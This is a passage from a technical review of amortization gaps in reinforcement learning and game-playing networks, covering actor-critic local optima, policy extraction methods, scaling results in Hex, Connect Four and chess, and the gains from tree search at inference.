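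Whether closing a gap helps depends on how the critic's errors differ between the two actions. Here the critic scores the first action 2 points higher than the second, but it overrates the first by 5 points and scores the second correctly, so switching from the second to the first lowers the true return by 3 points. The switch would help only if the critic overrated the first action by less than 2 points more than the second. If the first action's true value were 9, for example, the switch would raise the true return by 1 point, not the 2 that the critic predicts.

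Such cases arise systematically, because maximization favors actions that the critic overrates. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of zero and the critic misjudges each one independently, by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The highest score among them is almost certain to be +1. A network that picked actions without regard to these errors would average a score of zero, so its amortization gap would be about 1, but it would lose no return. Marino and colleagues warn that more flexible policy optimizers exploit such errors more. The gap is therefore a reliable guide to lost return only when the critic's errors are small compared with the differences between its scores.

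### Measuring against an optimum nobody knows

Each definition refers to a best answer, which researchers can usually only approximate. Cremer and colleagues couldn't compute the ceiling, log p(x), exactly, so they took the higher of two estimates that tend to fall below it. On simulated images they could also bound it from above, and the upper and lower bounds agreed to within 0.1 nat for the two simpler image sets and 1 nat for the photographs. Their amortization gap depends on q*, not on the ceiling.

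One way around the problem is to construct a case with a known answer. In *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference*, Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues (2026) generated 5,000 data points from a known rule and built the same rule into the model, so any error had to come from the encoder. On real images they had no such reference and could only compare the ELBOs of different encoders on held-out data. That comparison shows which encoder is better, but not how far any of them is from the optimum. Park and colleagues used expert policies as a stand-in for the optimum, so the errors they measured are only as accurate as the experts.

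Finding q* or π̂ also takes an optimizer, and the usual ones can stop in a local optimum. Say the network's action scores 8, a nearby peak reaches 8.2, and a distant peak reaches 10. Gradient steps from the network's action would stop at the nearby peak, giving a measured gap of 0.2 when the true gap is 2. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* includes this limit in its definitions, which take the optimum to be a local maximum and compare the encoder only with answers in its neighborhood. The measured gap can even be negative, which the true gap cannot be. This would happen on the constrained problems of Nguyen and colleagues if the gap were measured against their numerical solver, because the trained network outperformed it.

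For policies, the measured gap also depends on the critic. Marino and colleagues estimated amortization gaps by running extra gradient steps on the critic's score in 100 random states. They caution that the critic may be biased and that each kind of policy was trained with its own critic, so a gap of 3 for one policy and 2 for another may be on different scales.

The gap exists separately for each context, so an average can hide large losses in a few of them. An average of 1 could mean a loss of 1 in every context, or a loss of 100 in one context out of a hundred and none in the rest. A random sample of 100 contexts has a 37% chance of missing a failure that occurs in 1% of contexts.

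## Why a trained policy misses the best action its critic can see

A critic scores any action in any state, so a thorough enough search over its scores would find the action it rates highest. A policy network trained on the same critic often picks a worse one. Training may have stopped at a local peak of the scores, the network may be able to output only one cluster of actions where two are good, or the state may be unlike any in the training data. These causes have different remedies, and experiments since 2024 have begun to measure how much each one hurts performance.

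### Climbing the wrong peak

Actor-critic training moves the policy's action in the direction in which the critic's score rises. Suppose that in some state the critic scores an action u, between −1 and 1, as the larger of

6 − 20(u + 0.5)² and 10 − 20(u − 0.5)²

The critic's scores have a peak of 6 at u = −0.5, a valley at u = −0.1 and a peak of 10 at u = 0.5. A policy that starts at u = −0.3 moves to −0.5 and stays there, 4 points below the best score, because any small change from there lowers the score.

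A bigger network does not remove local optima from the Q-function the policy is trying to maximize. Gradient descent copes well with local optima in the space of a network's parameters, where millions of dimensions usually offer a way around them. But Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions*, point out that the policy must also climb the Q-function in the space of actions, where the task's rewards determine its shape regardless of network size.

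Even an accurate critic doesn't guarantee that the policy will find the best action. Tavakoli, Ghiassian and Rakićević (2024), in *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients*, built a problem with one state, a two-dimensional action and two reward peaks. The critic learned the rewards well, but the policy that followed its gradient ended on the lower peak under all three exploration strategies they tried. *Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs* (2025) describes a similar failure on a control problem with a known solution. The critic's mean squared error settled at about 0.0005 and the policy's at about 3.35. Early in training, the pair came very close to the true solution, then moved to a false one and stayed there for thousands of epochs.

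### Several actors, each on a simpler critic

Jain and colleagues chose tasks whose critics have many peaks. Some used simulated robots, such as a one-legged hopper, with most of the action space disabled so that only actions inside randomly placed spheres worked. Any other action gave the hopper no torque, and in the pendulum tasks it pushed the cart to the left. Other tasks required choosing from a large set of separate options, such as recommending one of 10,000 items. In these tasks, the network outputs a point in a continuous space and the program picks the nearest item, so the critic's score can jump between neighbouring points.

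Their method, SAVO, trains several policy networks ("actors") in sequence. The first is trained to maximize the critic's score as usual. The second is trained on a surrogate critic, which raises every score below the first actor's score up to that level. In the example above, the first actor is stuck at a score of 6, so the surrogate removes the lower peak and is flat at 6 except for a single hill between u = 0.05 and u = 0.95. The flat region has no slope to follow, so SAVO trains a network to approximate the surrogate smoothly, which can give the second actor a slope towards the hill. A third actor repeats the step, with the higher of the first two actors' scores as the new floor. SAVO then takes whichever of the actors' actions the original critic scores highest.

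Across seven tasks with ten runs each, SAVO outperformed six alternatives, including a single actor (the standard method TD3), extra samples around one actor's output, an ensemble of actors and an evolutionary search. Jain and colleagues conclude from returns and plots of the critic's scores that SAVO finds optimal actions more often, but they don't report how often it does. In their most direct test, they removed two of the three actors from a fully trained agent, and performance dropped significantly even though the critic was the same. On a simulated robot, adding actors raised the return from 1,108 to 2,927 and then to 3,517, while computing time rose from 0.062 to 0.088 and then to 0.122 seconds.

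Adding randomness to the policy did not reliably help. Soft actor-critic, which samples actions from a bell curve and gets a bonus for randomness, beat the single actor on some restricted tasks and lost to it on others. Jain and colleagues also tried resetting the network's parameters during training on one task, and it did not help. When they lifted the restrictions on the robots, the single actor did as well as SAVO. Local peaks can therefore greatly reduce a policy's performance, but these experiments provide little evidence of how common such peaks are, since the restrictions were there to create them.

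### Sampling, and critics with a known maximum

A method can also search for good actions far from the current one instead of following the critic's gradient. Tavakoli and colleagues' QMLE samples candidate actions in each state, scores them with the critic and keeps the best. It draws some candidates from the whole action space and others from a network trained to predict the best actions found earlier. Training raises the probability that this network gives to the best candidate, which doesn't require the critic's gradient. On the two-peak problem, QMLE stopped at the lower peak when all its candidates were close to the network's current output. When it also sampled from the whole action space, it found the higher peak under all three exploration strategies.

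Random sampling finds good actions far less often as the number of action dimensions grows. If the good region spans a tenth of the range in each dimension, a random action lands in it once in 100 tries with two dimensions and once in a million with six. Consistent with this, performance fell sharply when Tavakoli and colleagues removed the learned predictor, especially on tasks with many action dimensions. With the predictor in place, cutting the number of candidate actions from 1,000 to 2 barely affected final performance, because the network keeps what earlier searches found.

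QMLE matched or beat DDPG, the gradient-based method it most resembles, on 14 of 16 simulated control tasks, with far fewer training steps. It fell behind DMPO, a stronger method, on tasks with many action dimensions. QMLE and DDPG differ in several ways, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the gain came from escaping local peaks.

*Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues, 2025) removes the policy network and builds a critic whose maximum is easy to find. For each state, a network proposes N actions and a score for each. The critic's score for any other action is a weighted average of those N scores, in which nearby proposals count for more. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the critic's best action is always the proposal with the highest score. Choosing that proposal leaves no amortization gap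 relative to this critic, but the critic's network now has the difficult job of placing a proposal near each good action. The method performed about as well as TD3 on standard tasks and better than gradient-based methods on tasks with restricted actions.

### One peak for two good actions

A bell-curve policy loses little value by centring on one of two equally good actions, but it loses a lot when the training objective makes the curve cover both.

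This can happen in offline reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from a fixed record of past behaviour. Its training usually includes a penalty for straying from the recorded actions, because the critic's scores for unrecorded ones are unreliable. Take the earlier example in which −1 and +1 are equally common in the record, and let the critic's score be −(y² − 1)². The average squared distance from the record was y² + 1, so with a penalty of weight c the policy's best action maximizes

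−(y² − 1)² − c(y² + 1)

For c below 2, the maximum lies where y² = 1 − c/2. With c = 1 the policy settles at 0.71 or −0.71 and loses 0.25 points, and with c = 2 or more it settles at 0 and loses 1 point. A policy that can output both clusters can match the recorded actions without this compromise.

Flow and diffusion policies can do so. They start from random numbers and turn them into an action over several small steps, so different starting points can lead to different good actions. They are harder to train on a critic, because its gradient has to pass back through all the steps, which is often unstable. Li and Levine (2026), in *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching*, compared the options on 50 simulated tasks:

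| Policy and training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Flow, weighted imitation | 8 |
| Flow, sampling several actions and keeping the best | 34 |
| Flow compressed into one step, critic's gradient | 36 |
| Bell curve, critic's gradient | 40 |
| Flow, Li and Levine's method | 44 |
| The same, with a second network for small corrections | 46 |

Their method turns the critic's gradient at the finished action into a separate training target for each step. In theory, the flow policy trained by weighted imitation has the same optimum as theirs, so the difference between 8 and 44 reflects how well training reaches that optimum more than what the policy can represent. That optimum reweights the recorded behaviour in favour of high scores rather than selecting the critic's best action, and actions absent from the recorded behaviour keep a probability of zero. The method lets the policy have more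 than one peak but deliberately keeps it close to its data.

The bell-curve policy's average hides large differences between tasks. It scored 57 in a giant maze, where Li and Levine's basic method scored 18, but on moving two cubes it scored about 9 and their method scored 64. *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) also notes that bell-curve policies with an imitation penalty are among the best performers on an older standard benchmark.

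Even where flow policies win, several peaks may not be the reason. Pan and colleagues, who found few imitation tasks that favoured generative policies, also recorded new demonstrations from a deterministic policy, which gives only one action per state. Flow policies still succeeded more often than regression, 72% of the time against 64%. Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage to computing the action in several supervised steps, with noise added during training. A simple two-step policy did about as well as the flow policies. *MARS Policy* (2026) takes the middle position that a policy needs several clusters only at ambiguous decision points. Even a policy that can represent several clusters may not learn them in training. In a toy task with two equally good best regions, *GoldenStart* found both, while the flow-based baseline found only one, though one was enough for the maximum reward.

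### Extracting a policy from a fixed critic

Park and colleagues compared how much the critic and the policy each limit performance. They used methods that train the critic first and the policy afterwards, so they could pair a critic trained on little data with a policy trained on a lot, and vice versa. If the score rises only when the policy gets more data, the policy is the bottleneck. The study took 15,488 training runs in eight environments.

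They compared three ways of extracting a policy from the same critic. Weighted imitation copies the recorded actions and gives more weight to those the critic prefers. The gradient method climbs the critic's scores, with a penalty for leaving the record. The sampling method draws several actions from an imitation policy and plays the one with the highest score. Some of the scores, averaged over all amounts of data, were:

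| Task (critic) | Weighted imitation | Gradient | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data (IQL) | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data (SARSA) | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Ant maze with set goals (CRL) | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Kitchen (IQL) | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Robot arm with camera (IQL) | 23 | 20 | 14 |
| Ant maze, single task (IQL) | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Ant maze, single task (SARSA) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

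The gradient method did at least about as well as weighted imitation in 15 of 16 combinations of task and critic, and it nearly doubled the score on the walker. The choice of extraction method often mattered more than the choice of critic. The single-task ant maze was the exception, since no extraction method worked well with the SARSA critic there.

Weighted imitation makes poor use of a critic because it can only blend actions already in the dataset. The weights also grow exponentially with advantage, so a few actions can dominate. An action with an advantage of 10 can count about 3,000 times as much as one with an advantage of 2.

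Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) dispute this ranking in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that training a policy on a critic that new experience cannot correct pushes the policy towards actions the critic overrates. They identified the region containing about 95% of an imitation policy's actions, and found that two policies trained with the critic took 16.8% and 31.3% of their actions outside it. Their alternative is to train a flow policy by pure imitation, leave it unchanged, and use the critic to choose among its samples. Over 30 tasks with one type of critic, this raised average success from 47.89% to 68.49%. Their flow policy is more flexible than the policies in the 2024 study, which may explain part of the disagreement. But in Li and Levine's comparison, sampling from a flow policy did much worse than the best gradient methods, so neither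 approach is best in every setting.

Sampling also fails when it draws too many actions. *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026) tested it on a large robot model. As the number of samples grew, the chosen action's predicted advantage rose steadily while actual success collapsed. The chosen action was increasingly a rare one that the critic overrated. Four samples were enough on every task where the method succeeded at all.

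### States missing from the data

A policy's actions determine which states it reaches. If each step carries a 1% chance of leaving the states covered by the training data, about 13% of runs stay within them for 200 steps. Outside those states the policy has to extrapolate, and it can miss the best action even if the critic's scores have a single smooth peak.

The critic extrapolates in these states too, so the action it rates highest may be wrong. But Park and colleagues found that moving actions along the critic's gradient during a run improved results on many of eight tasks, so the critic evidently contained useful information that the policy had not learned to use. They also collected data from expert policies with different amounts of random noise. Noisier data generally gave better policies, because covering more states helped more than the worse actions hurt.

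Running the policy and training on the resulting data supplies the missing states directly. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 16 two-armed robots on eight real tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea. They trained a flow policy by Li and Levine's method on a mixture of old data and new experience, some of it with human corrections. Average success reached 95%, with the largest gains on the longest tasks. The system also used a new kind of critic, so we can't tell from this result how much the new states contributed.

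On long enough tasks, the policy is no longer the main problem. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) collected up to a billion steps of data for each of four hard simulated tasks, used more flexible policies and excluded goals that might require generalization beyond the data. Standard methods still levelled off far below full success, and all of them failed completely on the hardest task, moving eight cubes.

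They trace much of this to the critic. It learns the value of a state partly from its own estimate for the next state, so errors pass backwards and accumulate. They demonstrated this with a chain of up to 4,096 states, where one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. A critic that looks one step ahead must pass its estimates through 4,096 updates to cover the longest chain, while one that looks 64 steps ahead needs only 64. As the chain grew, the one-step method's performance fell faster than the 64-step method's. Looking several steps ahead also substantially improved results on the robot tasks. Even a policy that found the critic's best action in every state would inherit the critic's accumulated errors.

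## How the gap changes with model size, data and training

Board games show the effect of scale more clearly than robot tasks, where errors in the critic can hide it. A game's rules and result are known exactly, and on small boards a solver can provide perfect play for comparison. Researchers can also make a game harder by enlarging the board.

On a fixed task, a network's shortfall can shrink with scale without ever reaching zero. A network that plays almost perfectly on one board can also be far from perfect on a larger one. Most of the evidence is in Elo, so it measures the shortfall from optimal play or from a stronger program. That shortfall includes the effect of errors in the training targets as well as the amortization gap. The output format adds nothing to it in these games, because the network can choose any legal move.

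### Hex from 3×3 to 9×9

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one layer with one neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had each pair play 1,024 games. The program MoHex plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones set its rating to zero, and weaker players had negative ratings.

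For each board, Jones plotted the best rating that any network reached with a given amount of training compute. Every curve was flat at the level of random play, then rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, then flattened at perfect play. On the rising part, ten times more compute added about 500 Elo. An agent with twice its opponent's compute is therefore about 150 Elo stronger, and by the Elo formula it should score about 70%.

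Enlarging the board had regular effects too:

- The compute needed to do better than random play grew 4 times with each increment in board size.
- The compute needed for perfect play grew 7 times.
- The distance between random and perfect play grew by about 500 Elo.

Perfect play on the 9×9 board, six increments in board size above 3×3, takes about 118,000 times more compute than on the 3×3 board, but this was still only just under three hours on one graphics card. With compute held fixed on the rising part of the curve, each increment lowered the rating by about 430 Elo relative to perfect play. The curves from the small boards predicted those from the large boards well.

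These ratings are for networks that searched 64 positions per move, not for raw policies. Jones also varied the search on the 9×9 board from 1 to 512 positions. A network given ten times more training compute could reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the test-time compute. This held until the search was down to a single position, which leaves little beyond the network's own output.

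Jones expected test-time search to need much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could so easily substitute for the other. His explanation is that search at test time only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the moves in all the positions that might come up. Suppose that one hour of training with 15 seconds of search per move gives the same strength as ten hours of training with one second per move. If only one move is needed, the longer search takes far less time than nine more hours of training. The extra training saves 14 seconds per move, so it takes less time overall after about 2,300 moves.

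### Connect Four and Pentago

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) studied network size separately from compute. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to get five in a row and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. The hidden layers were 4 to 256 neurons wide. They trained each configuration six times from different random starts, for 10,000 steps each time.

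Elo is a logarithmic scale. If a player with rating r has playing strength γ = 10^(r/400), then player i's expected score against player j is γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ). On this measure, strength grew as a power of the number of parameters N:

γ ∝ N^0.88 in Connect Four and γ ∝ N^0.87 in Pentago

Ten times more parameters added about 350 Elo, and a network with twice its opponent's parameters should take about 65% of the points. When Neumann and Gros varied training compute and used the best network size for each budget, the exponent was 0.55 in both games, or 220 Elo for ten times more compute. The best network size grew about fourfold with each tenfold increase in compute. Jones's Hex results correspond to an exponent of about 1.3. Neumann and Gros don't know why the exponents differ so much, but suggest that the cause could be the games or that Jones made networks deeper as well as wider.

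In Connect Four, the trend held until the agents were almost perfect. The largest came within 10 Elo of a perfect solver, so they would be expected to score about 49 points out of 100 against it. Like the Hex agents, the Connect Four agents used tree search during play. Larger networks also learned more from the same number of training positions, so a small network could not make up for its size by being easier to train.

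### When larger networks play worse

Larger networks do not always play better. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, compared AlphaZero agents with networks of different sizes on Checkers and on Oware, a game in which players sow and capture seeds. Ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The agents had not reached perfect play, since Oware agents with different training settings got higher ratings.

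Their explanation starts from how often each position occurs in training. In Connect Four, the number of possible positions multiplies with every move, so openings recur constantly while most later positions are rare. The networks predicted the winner more accurately in common positions than in rare ones. A solver, by contrast, needs exponentially less time for the rare positions, because they come later in the game. A network trained on many contexts at once seems to use its limited capacity on the frequent ones first, whether or not they are hard.

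In Oware and Checkers, players capture pieces as the game goes on, so many games end in the same few nearly empty boards, which are among the most frequent positions in the training data. The largest Oware networks predicted these endings better than smaller networks did, but predicted the openings worse. They had learned the openings early in training and then partly forgot them, even as their average error kept falling. Neumann and Gros hypothesize that the networks learn endings at the expense of openings because an ending has a fixed result, while the value of an opening keeps changing as the players improve. Predicting endings well adds little playing strength, since even a crude search can solve those positions.

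### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues tested the effect of scale on chess networks that use no tree search. The networks learned to predict the win percentage that Stockfish assigns to each legal move in about 530 million positions, taken from 10 million human games on Lichess. For each move, a network assigns probabilities to 128 equal ranges between 0% and 100%, and its prediction is the mean of that distribution.

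With 9 million parameters, the network had a rating of 2025 in a tournament among programs and solved 88.9% of chess puzzles. With 136 million, it had a rating of 2259 and solved 94.5%, and with 270 million, it had a rating of 2299 and solved 95.4%. When the training set came from only 10,000 games, networks with 7 million parameters or more began to memorize it and did worse on new positions. This problem disappeared with 100,000 games.

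In two smaller experiments, strength also depended on how the parameters and data were used. Networks trained to predict the value of each move solved 83.3% of puzzles, against 77.5% for networks that predicted the value of a position and 65.7% for networks that predicted only Stockfish's chosen move. Most of this difference came from the number of training examples, since each position supplies about thirty move values but only one best move. In the other experiment, the number of layers changed while the number of parameters stayed the same, and puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32.

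Playing strength rose by about 200 Elo per tenfold increase in parameters between 9 and 136 million, and by about 130 Elo per tenfold increase between 136 and 270 million. The largest network trailed Stockfish by 412 Elo. At those rates, closing that gap would take roughly 120 to 1,200 times more parameters, if the trend continued that far. Ruoss and colleagues are unsure whether scale alone would be enough, and suggest that the architecture or the training method might have to change.

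### Why one network has two ratings

The largest network was rated 2895 in blitz games against humans on Lichess, about 600 points higher than against programs there (2299). Its tournament rating is also 2299 because the researchers used its Lichess rating against programs to set the tournament scale.

Most humans on Lichess rarely play programs, so the two groups are nearly separate pools, and the same rating can mean a different strength in each. Ruoss and colleagues give two further possible reasons for the difference. Their network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more reliably than humans do. Humans also tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on, and the network is bad at finishing won games. Its training labels gave every forced mate a win percentage of 100%, so a mate in three looked no better than a mate in five, and the network could switch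 between winning plans without completing any. The researchers partly fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all of them were clearly winning. The rating of 2895 therefore reflects some help from a search program in positions that were already won. Ruoss and colleagues did not measure how much each reason contributes.

Even the human rating comes from online play. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings for players of equal strength, and that nobody has tested these networks in long games. They prefer the word "master" to "grandmaster". Other searchless networks had similar results online. According to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), a Lichess bot that used only the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program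 modelled on AlphaZero, rated over 2600 in fast games. Stockfish had 3652 and Leela 3444 in April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026), but subtracting 2299 from either figure would be meaningless because those ratings come from a separate list for full chess engines.

### Stronger searchless networks

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, built a network with 191 million parameters that is stronger than the one with 270 million. They trained it on self-play games by Leela, which searched 600 positions for each move, to predict how the search divided its visits among the moves and who won the game. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a separate token and adjusts how strongly squares influence each other depending on the position. The opposite corner of the board, for instance, may matter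 more to a bishop than the next square does.

The network can play in two ways. It can choose the move to which it gives the highest probability, which takes one pass. It can also evaluate the position after each legal move and choose the best, which takes about twenty passes. Monroe and colleagues compared both with older networks in one tournament, on the scale where the 270-million-parameter network has 2299:

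| Network | Parameters (millions) | Elo | Operations per move (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, small | 9 | 2044 | 14.2 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, medium | 136 | 2257 | 215 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, large | 270 | 2299 | 427 |
| Older Leela network, one pass | 195 | 2096 | 12.5 |
| Older Leela network, each legal move | 195 | 2168 | 249 |
| Chessformer, one pass | 191 | 2374 | 7.6 |
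| Chessformer, each legal move | 191 | 2466 | 152 |

In one pass, Chessformer beat the 270-million-parameter network by 75 Elo with about 1/56 of the computation. It was also 278 Elo stronger than an older Leela network of almost the same size, a larger gain than the older chess networks got from a thirtyfold increase in parameters. The networks also differ in training, so architecture may not explain the whole difference. In a controlled comparison of networks with 4 million parameters, the new board representation added 83 Elo over a standard one.

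Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve the same network by training it on the results of games against itself, without any search. They argued that copying a search is not the best way to learn to play without one, because the copy meets different positions when it plays. After 2,000 training steps, their best version gained 17 Elo, give or take 8, and took 52% of the points in 1,000 games against the original. This was the best of many settings, so part of the gain is probably luck. The training mostly promoted moves that the network had already ranked second or third. The improved versions solved none of the 390 puzzles in which the original network gave the solution a probability below 5%. This fits the expectation that policy gradients learn unlikely actions slowly.

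Their experiment also shows that the average gap depends on which positions go into the average. They trained another copy of the network directly on puzzle solutions, and its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, while its playing strength fell by 258 Elo.

The best published searchless networks are therefore rated about 2390 when they use one forward pass to choose a move, and 2466 when they use one pass for each legal move. If ratings from this tournament are comparable with those from the earlier one, where Stockfish was rated 2711, Stockfish should score about 80 points out of 100 against the stronger version of Chessformer.

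### Approaching zero and reaching it

A gap that keeps shrinking may still have a floor. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, study formulas for how performance changes with scale, of which the simplest is

y = a + b·x^(−c)

Here y is the error, x is the size of the network or the amount of data or compute, and a is the error that would remain at infinite scale. Often we can't tell from measurements whether a is zero. Suppose the error falls from 10 to 1.9 when a network becomes 100 times larger. The formula 1 + 9x^(−0.5), where a is 1, fits these two points, and so does 10x^(−0.36), where a is 0. For a network 10,000 times larger than the first, the first formula gives an error of 1.09 and the second gives 0.36.

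Tic-tac-toe provides a more direct test because it is solved and small enough for researchers to check every legal position. AlphaZero agents learned to play it optimally with search, but *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) found that their value predictions were sometimes badly wrong in rarely visited positions, including confident predictions of a loss where the player could force a win. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) found that performance dropped considerably when the policy network played without search. Lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation, because a table could hold the right move for every position. AlphaZero's training only has to make the policy good enough for the search to work, and it seldom visits positions that good players avoid. The gap also appears in chess, a much larger game, where the engine in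 *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) had 1,658 Elo with its policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move.

Connect Four and Othello have far too many positions for such a table. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes networks for these two games whose weights were set by hand to encode rules of thumb. They won most games against random opponents and lost all 1,600 games against a program that used search. Because these networks were not trained, their losses do not show how well a trained network of the same size could play.

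### Harder and less familiar problems

In chess, the number of moves to a forced mate is a rough measure of difficulty. Miłosz and colleagues tested the original Chessformer, without search, on thousands of puzzles of each length. It solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. This decline is too large to be explained only by the extra moves, each of which has to preserve the mate. If the network were as accurate on every move as it is on mates in one, it would solve about 99.7% of mates in five. Their extra training raised the solve rate for mates in four to about 81%, so training can reduce the error on harder problems, but the rate still fell as puzzles got longer.

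A problem can also be hard for a network and easy for a conventional program. In the game of Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A program can determine the winner by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against correct play. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. If the last heap has 2 counters instead of 3, the same player can win. A small change in any heap can reverse the result, so a network that represents most of the board correctly but gets one heap wrong can't determine the winner.

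Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, found that AlphaZero-style training could master Nim only with fewer than 10 heaps, though they had expected it to cope with more than 50. On larger boards, the policy and value networks did no better than random guessing. Nim strategy depends on whether certain counts are odd or even, and engineers have long known how to set a network's weights by hand to decide this, so at least part of the difficulty lies in learning the rule from examples. In chess and Go, by contrast, part of the board usually gives some indication of who is winning, and a network can gradually improve on that estimate.

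Unfamiliar positions raise the error too, even when they are not especially difficult. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's chosen move, after removing all positions with features such as a third queen from the training data. The network chose Stockfish's top move 56% of the time on ordinary positions, 30% on boards with extra pieces, and 23% on starting positions with the back row shuffled. In the shuffled positions, its move was among Stockfish's top ten 89% of the time, so many of its other choices may have been only slightly worse. Agreement fell to 2% on artificial boards where White had up to 4 rooks and 15 knights against a lone king. White is winning easily in such positions, but the training data contained nothing like them, and about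 a tenth of the network's moves were illegal.

In the travelling salesman problem, a courier must find the shortest round trip, so researchers can measure the shortfall directly as the extra length of the network's route. Most earlier networks for this task used 1 to 3 million parameters in the part that builds the route. *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) enlarged this part and found that the extra length generally shrank, though not steadily, and some deep networks beat wider ones with more parameters. *LRM-1B* (2025), which describes a routing network with a billion parameters, found that performance followed a power law in model size. Larger networks evidently find better routes, but no known method for this class of problem is both fast and always exact.

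### The limit on a fixed amount of work

Chessformer performs 7.6 billion operations for each one-pass move, whether the position contains an immediate mate or a mate in twenty. A fixed amount of work per answer sets a limit on what any network can do, and the argument for it is short:

1. Suppose that problems come in sizes n, and that every correct method needs at least t(n) operations on the hardest problem of size n. Suppose also that t(n) grows without bound.
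2. A network that performs at most B operations per answer is one such method.
3. For sizes where t(n) is greater than B, the network must therefore give a wrong answer to at least one problem.

Suppose solving a problem of size n exactly takes at least 2ⁿ operations. A network limited to 7.6 billion operations can then be exact at most up to size 32, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. With ten times more operations, it could be exact at most up to size 36. Training doesn't remove the limit, because the weights hold a finite amount of information and can store the answers to only a finite number of problems.

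Many networks do more work on longer inputs, and a transformer's work grows roughly with the square of the length. Some problems need work that grows faster than that. Chess on ever larger boards provably takes exponentially growing time in the worst case, so no transformer that answers in one pass could play it perfectly at every size. The same is true of the travelling salesman problem if P ≠ NP, which is widely believed but unproved.

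The argument does not apply to ordinary chess, because an 8×8 board has a finite number of positions, and an enormous network could in principle store the best move for each. With more than 10⁴⁰ positions, though, this is not practical. The limit prevents a network from being exact on every problem, but its average error could still be small. For the travelling salesman problem with points on a flat map, fast methods can even come within any chosen percentage of the shortest route.

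The same argument applies to search programs with a fixed time limit, and Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move also makes mistakes. But a search program can spend more time on a hard position without new training. A network that answers in one pass uses the same amount of computation on every position, so its designers can only increase it for all positions at once.

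## How far extra computation at inference closes the gap

Refinement at inference adds computation for each individual problem after the network's single pass. Every form of it uses a score, such as a critic's estimate, the results of a set of tests or the outcome of a game, and how much it helps depends heavily on the score's accuracy.

### Tree search in Go and chess

In 2017, Silver and colleagues tested their largest AlphaGo Zero network in a tournament with and without tree search. Without search, the network played the move to which it gave the highest probability and had an Elo rating of 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, it was rated 5,185. By the Elo formula, the raw network should win about one in every 211,000 games against the version that searches, though nobody can check the formula over so large a difference. The raw network was still a strong player, rated only 89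 points below AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion in 2015 and searched with 176 graphics processors.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* measures the steps between no search and a deep one. Its engine has a network of 6.3 million parameters, trained by the AlphaZero method, and played against versions of Stockfish 13 that could examine only a fixed number of positions per move:

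| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first 100 searches brought half of the total gain. Each rating comes from 100 games and is uncertain by about 50 points either way. Against a weaker setting of Stockfish, the gain from the last step was 179 points instead of 137. At the two largest budgets, 4 and 16 searches ran at once. Simultaneous searches choose their branches without one another's results, so the table may understate the value of the extra searches.

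Tree search helps this much because it improves the network's estimates of moves as well as the choice among them. Suppose the network gives its highest estimate to a move that wins a pawn. The search follows the opponent's replies, and if one of them is dangerous, the estimate for the move drops and later simulations explore a safer alternative. When a line reaches the end of the game, the rules determine the score, so the search doesn't need the network's estimate.

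A weak network still limits what search can achieve. The same project trained a network with 470,000 parameters, about a thirteenth of the original size, on positions from the larger network's training. With 100,000 searches per move, the small network had a rating of 2,873, lower than the large network's rating with 1,000 searches.

### A network that refines its own answer

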